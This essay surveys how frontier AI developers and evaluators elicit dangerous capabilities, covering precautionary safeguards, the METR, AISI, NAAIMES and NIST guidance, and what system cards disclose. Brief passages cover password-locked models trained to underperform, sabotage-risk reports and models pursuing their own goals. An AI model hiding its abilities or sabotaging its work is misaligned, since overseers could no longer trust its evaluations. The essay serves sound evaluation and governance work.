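A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability can apply the safeguards anyway, which is called precautionary classification. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this for a long time before any model was demonstrably close to the threshold. Version 3 does not repeat the general rule, although it keeps the existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

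Under the rule, a developer needs good evidence to avoid extra safeguards, so poor elicitation should lead to stricter treatment, the reverse of its usual effect. But this only works if the people judging the evidence admit when it is poor. At Anthropic, those people were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also decided whether to release the model.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the next level up in its system, as a precaution. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters for dangerous requests about weapons.

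In July 2025, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI later took the same precautionary approach to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes that coding model as the company's first launch to be treated as High in this category. A model at this level could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations.

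OpenAI was also uncertain at first about GPT-6 Astra, but it later made a definite classification. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the higher "Critical" level, at which a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Reuters (August 2026), in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

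### When precaution can replace better elicitation

If a developer will apply the High safeguards as a precaution whatever the next test shows, another month of elicitation to determine whether a model is slightly above or below the High threshold won't change that decision. The time may be better spent trying to break the safeguards.

A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution doesn't need to establish whether the model has reached the threshold for them, but it still has to rule out the next threshold. Suppose one level of safeguards begins when a model can complete two-hour hacking tasks, and a stricter level begins at eight hours. A weak test puts the model at 40 minutes. If better elicitation would raise that sixfold, as a larger token budget did in AISI's cyber tests, the model's real level is four hours and the first set of safeguards is enough. If it would raise the result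 twelvefold, the real level is eight hours and the developer needs the stricter set.

Anthropic's policy required that, when the company upgraded a model to ASL-3, it run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the level above. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic therefore no longer needed better elicitation to decide on ASL-3, but still needed it to rule out ASL-4.

OpenAI's framework has no tier above Critical, so there was no higher threshold to rule out for Astra's cyber capability. However, OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model must cover development as well as release, so testing has to start earlier. A developer that discovers the capability just before launch may already have run the model for weeks without adequate protection.

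Elicitation also helps a developer design safeguards. A filter against biological misuse has to distinguish ordinary science from help that would make a weapon easier to build. If testers never discovered that the model could, for example, troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure, the filter might not cover such requests. Blocking all of biology would make the model much less useful to doctors and researchers.

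Filters and account checks work when people use a model through the developer's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. A developer that wants to publish the weights can't rely on these safeguards to compensate for weak testing, so it needs much better evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, without them on the same day. The decision about Sonnet 4 depended on ruling the capability out, so under-elicitation could still have made it wrong.

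METR's example framework presumes that a new model reaches the biological tier if it performs similarly on relevant benchmarks to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all of which received precautionary treatment. Better evidence, such as a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices, could overturn this presumption. Developers therefore don't have to prove danger again for every model, but a weak benchmark test could still make a new model look less capable than these three.

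Finally, precaution is harder to apply when crossing a threshold requires the developer to make an argument rather than apply a standard set of filters. Anthropic's earlier policy required a detailed case that any model able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company would not cause catastrophic harm by pursuing its own goals. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

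Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The report made the capability judgement less important but did not replace it. Any argument about sabotage risk depends partly on what the model could do if it tried to cause harm, and the developer can establish that only through elicitation.

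## Published guidelines from evaluators and government institutes

Developers' safety frameworks describe what a company will test for, and some describe the attacker it has in mind, but they contain little about how to test. Independent evaluators, government institutes and an industry body have published more practical guidance. None of it binds a developer by itself, but a regulator deciding whether a provider's elicitation was state of the art needs something to compare it with, and these documents are the obvious place to start.

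### Sorting failures before scoring them

METR (2024) wrote what is probably still the most detailed public procedure for capability elicitation. METR designed it for autonomous agents, though much of the method would work for other risks. The aim is to estimate what a model could do after moderate further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of it. The evaluator fixes whatever takes little effort, then judges which of the remaining failures someone else could easily fix.

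1. The evaluator fine-tunes the model at least enough that it follows instructions, uses tools and pursues a goal, and gives it the best available scaffold.
2. The evaluator runs the model on a development set, a group of tasks that the team may study and tune against, and looks at why the model failed.
3. The team sorts the failures by how easily someone could fix them, and works on the most important ones.
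4. The team runs the improved model on a separate test set.
5. The team reads every test run that fell short, repairs the superficial failures, and leaves the others in the score.

The difficult part is the sorting, for which METR uses three categories:

- A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and the same fix works on nearly any task. The model refuses on ethical grounds, for example, or a bug cuts off the task instructions.
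- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in a long task.
- A trade-off has an easy fix on one task that may do harm on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.

METR also gives tests for telling a bad habit from a real limitation. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a bad habit, and the errors it causes should mostly go in the same direction. If a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, a sentence in the prompt might fix the problem. If it sometimes overestimates difficulty and sometimes underestimates it, it is probably bad at judging difficulty.

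METR has a rule for when to stop eliciting, which the EU Code lacks. A team may stop once it has dealt with every spurious failure on the development set and addressed all major types of remaining failure. If new types keep appearing, it may stop after addressing the five most important. Five is a fairly arbitrary number, but it lets a team finish. The rule doesn't depend on whether scores have levelled off, so a team could satisfy it even when a larger token budget would still help.

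At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy approach that would predictably produce a large gain in the model's performance. METR doesn't expect them to rule out that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works. Ideally, another team would then check the declaration by trying to get a higher score.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the scoring method comes from METR's example protocol for testing autonomous models. The protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, and tasks at each higher level take about four times as long as those below. The evaluator adds up the model's success rates at all the levels to get a total L, and converts it into a time horizon H, measured in hours:

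H = 4^L / 60

A test set has ten tasks at each level from 0 to 4. The model solves 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0 of them, so L = 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.5, and the horizon is 32 minutes. The evaluator reads the 25 failed transcripts and finds four spurious failures, one at each level from 1 to 4. Two are refusals, one comes from a truncated prompt, and in one the model gave up with most of its budget left. METR's guidelines allow the evaluator to fix the fault and either rerun the task or let the model continue, or to count the run as a success. Counting all four as successes raises L to 2.9 and the horizon to about 56 minutes.

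The evaluator then has to allow for later improvement. METR does not set the size of this adjustment because it depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. A developer about to publish the weights, for instance, should allow for any fine-tuning other people might do. In the example, retests of older models suggest that a year of improvements in elicitation doubles the time horizon, and the developer treats two hours as the dangerous level.

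| What the evaluator does with the failures | L | Measured horizon | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all 25 in the score | 2.5 | 32 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Counts the four spurious ones as successes | 2.9 | 56 minutes | 111 minutes |
| Also counts three real ones as successes by mistake | 3.2 | 84 minutes | 169 minutes |

The three mistakes push the model past the dangerous level, which might lead the developer to delay a release. Each task the evaluator reclassifies multiplies the horizon by about 1.15, so seven reclassifications are enough to raise it from 32 minutes to 84.

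Even when a failure is correctly labeled spurious, counting it as a success can also overstate ability, because a model that stops refusing may still fail the task. Rerunning the task takes longer but avoids this error. If the older models improved partly because someone fixed their refusals and bugs, applying the margin by doubling a score that already includes such repairs counts the same improvement twice.

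In a test this small, chance affects the result as much as labelling does. If each task is run once and each result is treated as an independent draw at the average rate for its level, the 95% confidence interval around the 56-minute figure is about 28 to 110 minutes. METR's second stopping rule addresses this problem. A developer whose safety argument requires 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold must repeat all the tasks until the whole interval is below it, and must apply a statistical correction for having chosen when to stop. Otherwise, the developer must treat the model as above the threshold.

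METR suggested, as a very conservative bound, that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold scale-up. The model in the example seems to qualify at 56 minutes, but its confidence interval includes one hour, so the evaluator would have to keep testing. The bound is probably of little use for today's frontier models, since AISI has already measured a horizon of about four hours for one of them on hacking tasks.

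### Guarding against a convenient label

A developer that wants a low score can label spurious failures as real, or dismiss successes as flukes. METR's rules are stricter about dismissing successes. Once a model has solved a task, the evaluator may alter and rerun it only if the code has a clear bug, or if a new human attempt shows that the task has become significantly easier. To exclude a task because the model memorised the answer, the evaluator needs specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from an existing solution, and not just an unusually high score. If exclusions and reruns lower the total score significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

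A third party can check the labels by reading the transcripts. Each run counted as a failure needs an explanation of what went wrong and why the evaluator was justified in not fixing it.

METR also suggests testing the elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, which developers have trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluator can match the score the model gets with the password without using it, the procedure is strong enough to uncover at least this kind of hidden ability. METR considered this test useful but did not firmly require it.

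In its example protocol, METR budgets a few million dollars for the whole evaluation and recommends spending at least twice the cost of human labour on each task. For an eight-hour task and an expert who charges $100 an hour, the minimum is $1,600 of computation, about 27 times the cost of the most expensive run in AISI's tests at 50 million tokens. METR's rule has the advantage of adjusting automatically, because the budget grows with the labour cost of the task and cheaper tokens buy longer runs.

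When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or tested whether its types of failure were natural categories. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *Resources* labels the whole collection version 0.1, an early working draft that METR expected to contain many mistakes.

METR has since changed how it reports ability. Its best-known measure is now the length of task that a model completes half the time, estimated from a fitted curve instead of by adding up success rates by level. The cyber tier in its 2025 example framework uses the same kind of measure. NAAIMES was still referring evaluators of AI agents to the 2024 protocol in July 2026.

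### Elicitation as an experiment

AISI published its protocol on 16 July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* page. Its researchers had found that elicitation methods were inconsistent and often didn't transfer between models and tasks, so they spent two months standardising their experiments. The result is a checklist for AISI's own teams, which AISI summarises publicly. Much of it is ordinary experimental practice that evaluators had not always followed:

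- **Baseline.** Researchers establish a starting score, because without one nobody can tell what a technique added. If a plain prompt solves 20% of tasks and a new scaffold solves 35%, the gain is 15 percentage points.
- **Type of analysis.** They decide what kind of analysis they will run. Comparing two scaffolds fairly, for instance, is a different exercise from finding the highest score that any scaffold can reach.
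- **Pilot study.** They run a small trial, which can expose a broken tool before it ruins an expensive run.
- **Separate data.** They prevent leakage between the tasks they tune on and the tasks they report, and account for differences between the two groups. A scaffold tuned on short web exercises may not help with attacks on a large network.
- **Negative results.** They also report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

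Negative results also help readers judge whether an apparent improvement is due to luck. If a team tries twenty prompts that make no real difference and scores each on the same 25 tasks, one will look good by chance. With a true success rate of 50% and independent results, the best prompt would score about 69% on average. A reader who sees only that prompt would think the team had found a large improvement. Testing it on new tasks would reveal the mistake.

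The checklist also covers what AISI calls craftsmanship. Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve its performance. The last standard is demanding, but AISI's summary includes no test for whether a team has met it. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms, which its working group coordinates.

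AISI relates elicitation to attackers more explicitly than METR does. It distinguishes technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, which don't always go together. For example, a biologist may write very good questions about viruses without knowing how to build a scaffold, while a software engineer may build a very good scaffold but be unable to tell whether the model's answers about biology are right.

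An evaluator could use this distinction by running the same tasks under different limits, since a single score at maximum effort can't show how much the danger depends on the user's skill. One run might represent an amateur with plain prompts and a small budget, and another an expert with multiple agents and a large budget. If the expert's score is much higher, most of the danger comes from skilled users. If the scores are close, safeguards have to stop amateurs as well.

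AISI is also interested in using elicitation to forecast future models' capabilities, since what a model can do today with a lot of help may resemble what a later model can do with little. Such forecasts could help a developer decide how much margin to leave for future gains, though AISI presents the approach as promising rather than established.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since paid more attention to transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much each extra unit of engineering effort would gain. AISI has also released an engineering playbook, described in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, with more of the methods behind its tests.

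METR's requirement that someone read every failed run has become hard to meet. Fifty million tokens is roughly 37 million words, which would take a person about 2,500 hours to read. Much of that may be repeated context, but even a tenth would take 250 hours. NAAIMES accepts automated scanners as a supplement, provided evaluators check a representative sample of the scanners' findings against human judgement.

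### How much data to hold back

The 2026 guidance from NAAIMES is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It describes tuning on the same data that produces the final score as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for experimenting by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. It says nobody should look at the final group while tuning.

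These proportions can leave too few tasks for a precise result. With a benchmark of 100 tasks, about 25 would remain, and the score of a model that solved half of them would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb because the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more. With 1,000 tasks, an evaluator might tune on 100 and keep 900, reducing the margin to about 3 points.

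METR lets evaluators repair some failures after seeing the test results, which is in tension with a rule against looking at the final tasks. METR could argue that fixes for spurious failures work almost anywhere, so they don't tailor the model to the test. That holds for a crashed server but is less convincing when the evaluator adds a hint to the prompt. NAAIMES also allows reruns after bugs, as long as evaluators document the problem and their response. An evaluator could satisfy both sets of guidelines by publishing the scores from before and after repairs.

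NAAIMES also warns about problems unrelated to prompts. To save money, the company that hosts a model may shorten its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) or store its parameters at lower precision, and either can make the model perform worse. It advises evaluators to compare a small sample of results with published scores, investigate large differences, and record which host they used and whether the model's safeguards were on.

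The guidance leaves out many of the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities. It only partly covers agents, and it excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and studies of whether AI helps human users. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still not know whether a score is enough to rule out a capability.

### US guidance on measurement

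The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats elicitation mainly as a measurement problem. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. The draft calls capability elicitation "performance optimisation".

NAAIMES adopts NIST's principles for test design, which are comparability between models, realism and cost control. Comparability can conflict with elicitation. Giving every model the same prompt makes results easier to compare, but a model may do badly because the prompt doesn't suit it. NAAIMES recommends always scoring answers the same way, but deciding how far prompts and settings may differ based on the purpose of the test. A buyer choosing between two models may want identical prompts, while someone trying to rule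 out a dangerous capability should give each model whatever prompt works best for it.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a submission from a small organisation, notes that the draft also covers scaffolds, agents' budgets and stopping conditions. A stopping condition here probably means the point at which a single run ends, such as when the agent has used all its tokens. That would not help evaluators decide when they had tried enough scaffolds.

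NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NIST sought public comment by 31 March 2026, including on which practices are already best practice and which are only emerging. The answer could matter in Europe, where an AI Office official could cite an emerging technique on NIST's list as evidence of the state of the art.

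An earlier document, NIST AI 800-1, concerns misuse more directly. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page describes the second draft, from January 2025, as best practices for managing the risk that people will deliberately use a model to cause harm. *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), objected that the first draft's request for a "methodological description" was too vague, and proposed listing details such as prompts and inference parameters. The objection is fair, since "we tested the model with tools" describes a method but wouldn't let anyone judge the elicitation.

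CAISI's separate advice on cheating concerns scores that are too high. CAISI recommends reading transcripts, closing loopholes in tasks and giving models clear rules, and NIST also suggests standardising what agents may do in each benchmark. Standard limits make results easier to compare, but in a misuse test they may prohibit something an attacker would do. If a model finds a password in a file that the designers forgot to delete, the score no longer measures the intended skill. But a real attacker would use the password, so the evaluator should probably record the event instead of just deleting the run.

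NIST AI 800-3 covers statistical uncertainty in test scores. NIST applied its method to 22 models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better error bars are useful, but they only describe variation within the chosen set-up, so a score of 30% with a margin of 2 points can still greatly understate a model's capability if the scaffold was poor. The August 2026 draft of NIST AI 200-2 is more general. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, and NIST intends them to adapt the method to their needs.

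### What the industry has agreed on

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, has begun publishing practices that its members share. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member companies. The forum describes the practices as high-level and not exhaustive.

The forum's publications could still have legal weight. A document that providers wrote together is unusually direct evidence of best practice as the EU Code defines it, though not of the state of the art.

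Commercial evaluators have also tried to define what a good test requires. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) drew on experience at Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular. They noted that the field had not yet agreed on a clear definition of a good evaluation, which helps explain why the published guidelines differ so much.

### Could any of them serve as a compliance test?

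The three sets of guidelines with the most to say about elicitation differ on almost every point that a regulator would need to check.

| | METR, 2024 | AISI, 2025 summary | NAAIMES, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to stop | After fixing spurious failures and the major or top five other types | After exhausting useful prompt techniques | When elicitation suits the purpose of the test |
| Fine-tuning | Basic fine-tuning as a minimum | Not among the listed techniques | Not among the listed practices |
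| Budget | At least twice the cost of human labour per task, in the example protocol | Depends on the attacker's resources | Balance statistical precision against cost |
| Attacker | May modify the model or try many approaches | Varies by technical skill, knowledge and computing power | Left to the evaluator's objectives |
| Records | Reasons for every failure, red flags and a signed declaration | Positive and negative results in a common format | Settings tried and discarded, with reasons, and full logs |

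METR's guidelines come closest to a compliance test, because an outsider could answer several of the questions with a yes or no. Did the team read every failed run? Does each remaining failure have an explanation? Did the team deal with the five most important types of failure before it stopped? The best question is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score, because it addresses the quality of the elicitation, not just the paperwork. But METR doesn't say how fast or how large the improvement has to be. A regulator would need to set a threshold, such as a gain of 10 percentage points within two weeks, and find a second team with access to the model.

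NAAIMES's rules on data and records would be easier to enforce. An auditor can check the logs to see whether tasks used for tuning also appeared in the final test. NAAIMES also considers preregistration best practice, with evaluators writing down and approving their plans before they start work on a model. A dated plan would make it harder to stop at a convenient score and invent a reason afterwards. But a team could keep complete records and still make little effort to elicit capabilities, so these rules would work only alongside a standard for that effort.

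AISI's account of attackers fits the Code's requirement to match relevant misuse actors. A regulator could use it to ask whether a provider had considered attackers' skill, knowledge and computing power separately, but it gives no numbers, so a provider could still assume a weak attacker.

The provisional status of these documents is another obstacle. METR calls its recommendations guesses and NIST calls its practices preliminary, so a company accused of departing from either could quote those words in its defence. This defence would be stronger if the company had documented a better method than if it had ignored the guidelines. It would be weaker on points where several bodies agree, such as separating tuning tasks from final tasks and recording what the evaluators did.

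*Declare and Justify (2024)* suggests that evaluators state and justify each assumption behind a safety claim, including the assumption that they elicited the model adequately. Regulators could then proceed without first agreeing on a complete procedure. For example, a developer might declare that no realistic attacker could raise the score above 40%, and support this with results from three scaffolds, a range of token budgets and a failed attempt by another team to improve on them. The regulator could reject the claim for weak evidence even if it had no rule on how many scaffolds a developer must try.

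## What developers disclose about their elicitation

METR, AISI and NAAIMES all ask evaluators to document how they elicited a model. But a developer that has signed the Code must give the AI Office far more detail than it must give the public, so researchers, journalists and customers who doubt a rule-out claim usually have to work from the system card.

### What the AI Office receives

Under Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's Code, a Model Report must contain every evaluation result relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the provider must describe the tasks, the scoring and how it elicited the model. It must also describe the access and resources its testers had, from which the AI Office should be able to learn how much compute the testers could use and whether they had a helpful-only version of the model.

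The provider must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited". This probably means elicited to the standard in Appendix 3.2, since the clause refers to that appendix, though the wording sounds stricter. The AI Office could still quote the phrase to a provider that stopped testing while scores were rising.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any runs that materially affected the provider's understanding of a risk. An official could read the samples and notice that the model refused a task or that a tool crashed. However, five samples will reliably reveal only very common faults. If refusals spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would have about a 41% chance of including one. That chance would reach 95% only if refusals spoiled about 45% of the runs. The AI Office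 can ask for more samples, and 29 would give it a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 10% of the runs.

Providers must give the AI Office the report by the time they release the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still submit an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model, including its safety margins, but this need not include the information in Measure 7.3. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns how the provider elicited its capabilities.

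Measure 10.1 covers records that the AI Office sees only if it asks. Providers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including their "results and strategies", for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of key decisions and be able to justify each best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method they rely on to comply with the Code. A provider that capped its runs at 10 million tokens should therefore have a recorded reason for the cap. But the ten-year rule doesn't clearly extend to these justifications, and the provider doesn't have to gather them in one place until the AI Office requests them.

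### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 requires a provider to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the risk assessment results, but the measure doesn't mention elicitation. The provider may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. The provider doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

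A signatory could therefore describe its scaffolds to the AI Office in detail and publish only one sentence about them. The US state laws also allow developers to publish summaries in their transparency reports. Most of what the public knows about elicitation comes from details that developers chose to include in their system cards.

### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, sets out what a system card should contain so that outsiders can judge a developer's chemical and biological benchmark tests. Developers can use it as a checklist, and reviewers to grade existing reports. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes "gold standard" examples of reporting. Some criteria are alternatives, and which one applies depends on whether a test has human or automatic graders.

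Three of the criteria are about elicitation. The report should identify the exact model version tested, state which safety measures were active during the test and how the testers adapted to them, and describe the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail.

Several STREAM criteria in other categories also help readers judge elicitation. To meet them, a developer should report how many times it ran the test, the results under alternative conditions such as a different prompt or scaffold, what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and how long it had to interpret the results before release. STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, so a full and honest description of weak elicitation would still earn credit.

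### Three system cards from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. They chose these reports partly because few others were as detailed, so the average report at the time was probably worse. The companies published the reports before STREAM existed, so they couldn't have followed it.

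For most tests, two researchers independently scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed the scores and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. Only one researcher did the initial scoring for Gemini. The researchers invited the companies' safety teams to challenge the results before finalising them.

The reports varied considerably, even from one test to another:

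- **o3:** OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biological risk questions.
- **Claude 4:** Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 had been at least partially met by at least one company, and eight of those had been fully met. Developers could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

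None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included full details of elicitation. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many reports give basic information about elicitation. But readers need more to judge whether a score is close to the model's true ability or whether better-tailored elicitation would have raised the score. None of the reports gave an example question, and none gave concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion.

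Readers can be misled even when a developer names its method, as OpenAI's virology result shows. OpenAI reported using a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. On that version, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 had not improved. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI released its report, so OpenAI could hardly have cited it. The difference came from the test's format, but a low token cap could also hide an improvement.

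The comparison covers only three reports and one type of test, and its authors thought that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

### Access and resources in earlier reports

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader set of 20 evaluation reports published between October 2023 and February 2025, some from developers and others from outside evaluators such as METR and AISI. It proposes a standard format, the audit card, for the background a reader needs to interpret an evaluation. It also scores each report from 0 to 2 on nine items, where 2 means comprehensive reporting.

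The average score was 0.86. Reports scored higher for describing their procedures (1.15 on average) than for stating the testers' access and resources (0.35). Only seven reports mentioned details such as the level of access, the computing budget or the time available, and none earned full marks for it. Only some described their scaffolds in detail. Several reports by outside evaluators also scored zero on access and resources, so developers' secrecy can't explain all of the omissions.

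Lack of time may partly explain why developers don't disclose more. One of the ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that resources are hard to measure when an evaluation is chaotic. The researchers acknowledge that fuller reporting means more work for teams that are already short of time, although recording a token limit should take very little effort.

Governance documents hadn't put much pressure on evaluators to disclose their access and resources either. Only two of the 21 laws, guidelines and company policies in the study required or recommended it. One was the EU's framework, which the researchers assessed using the AI Act and the third draft of the Code.

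### What the Future of Life Institute found

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' public reports with the elicitation requirements in Appendix 3.2. It found disclosed techniques for three of them:

- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported up to five attempts on long virology tasks, prompts revised after studying failures, tools for biological and cyber tests, and helpful-only versions.
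- For GPT-5, OpenAI reported twelve attempts on hacking challenges. It also mentioned custom training, scaffolds and prompts, but did not specify which evaluations used each of them.
- For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts on cyber tasks. On machine-learning research tasks, it used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, which both come to about 32 hours.

The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned".

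This comparison shows which elicitation techniques companies disclosed, not how well they used them. A company may have done excellent work without disclosing it, or used every technique on a long list badly. But readers have no reason to credit a company with elicitation it never described.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and added Mistral. Meta had moved from no disclosure to one of the most specific entries. The only technique listed for xAI's Grok 4.1 was testing versions without safeguards. The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral were "Not Mentioned". Mistral has signed the Code, but this entry doesn't show that it breached the Code.

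The index's summary also credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation". The table can't support that judgement by itself, since it records how clearly each company explained its methods. The institute notes it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

### Four models in 2026

The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found in the documents for four models. Cybench is a benchmark of hacking challenges, and Kali Linux is an operating system that comes with hacking tools.

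| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | pass@1 on Cybench, with 10 trials per challenge | pass@12 on hacking challenges, from 16 runs each | None listed | pass@1 to pass@30 on Cybench |
| Token budget | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Tools | Biology and search tools; a test version of part of the Firefox browser | Linux machines with hacking tools; a browser for biology tasks | Command line and Python | Kali Linux, with permission to install more software |
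| Scaffold | Agent software for long virology tasks | Software that runs the model's commands | Custom controller for cyber tests; a METR scaffold for AI research | Simple agent that condenses long histories |
| Helpful-only or reduced-refusal versions | Weapons and AI research tests | Given to outside researchers | None listed | Weapons and social engineering tests |

The institute gives examples instead of a full inventory, so a company may have disclosed a detail even if its entry is empty. Still, the institute lists no token budget for any of the four models, although these budgets can change results greatly.

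The entries for attempts show why a score means little without its scoring rule. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. The same model would score 10% under Anthropic's rule, about 72% under OpenAI's and about 96% at Meta's upper limit of 30 attempts. Reporting a range, as Meta does, is the most informative choice because readers can pick the number of attempts that suits the attacker they have in mind.

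The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to the report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, which describes Google DeepMind's tools and scaffolds. Readers have to assume that the same set-up applied to the new model. The card itself mentions Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. Google DeepMind also modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, though the institute notes that the company disclosed and described the changes.

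Detailed disclosure doesn't always let outsiders repeat a test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depended on internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or settings unavailable through public APIs. It described similar practices as common across the industry. It also found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and about whether its models had trained on test questions.

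A developer testing for dangerous capabilities should use the strongest methods it has, even if that means using a private set-up. But outsiders who get a lower score through the public API can't tell whether the developer exaggerated its result or their own elicitation was weaker.

### Which details developers have reason to withhold

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because the details could help attackers or have commercial value. Publishing test questions also risks contamination, where the questions end up in the training data of later models. These are good reasons to withhold some details, but they hardly apply to others that a reader needs to judge a rule-out claim.

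| Detail | What a reader can judge from it | Reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and whether it refused requests | Whether refusals lowered the score | Weak |
| Number of attempts and scoring rule | How the score compares with what a persistent attacker could achieve | Weak |
| Token cap, and whether scores were still rising | Whether the result is only a lower bound | Modest: attackers could learn how much to spend |
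| Type of scaffold and list of tools | Whether testers had what an attacker would have | Modest |
| Exact prompts and scaffold code | Whether the elicitation was skilful | Strong: misuse and trade secrets |
| Full set of test questions | Whether the test fits the threat | Strong: misuse and contamination |

Misuse is the most serious concern about disclosing elicitation methods. A prompt that gets a model to troubleshoot the production of a pathogen could be almost as useful to an attacker as the answer. A statement that testers made ten attempts per task with a helpful-only version would be much harder to misuse. Anyone running a model can find out how much money to spend by spending more until the results stop improving, so a developer would gain little by withholding its token cap to keep attackers from learning this.

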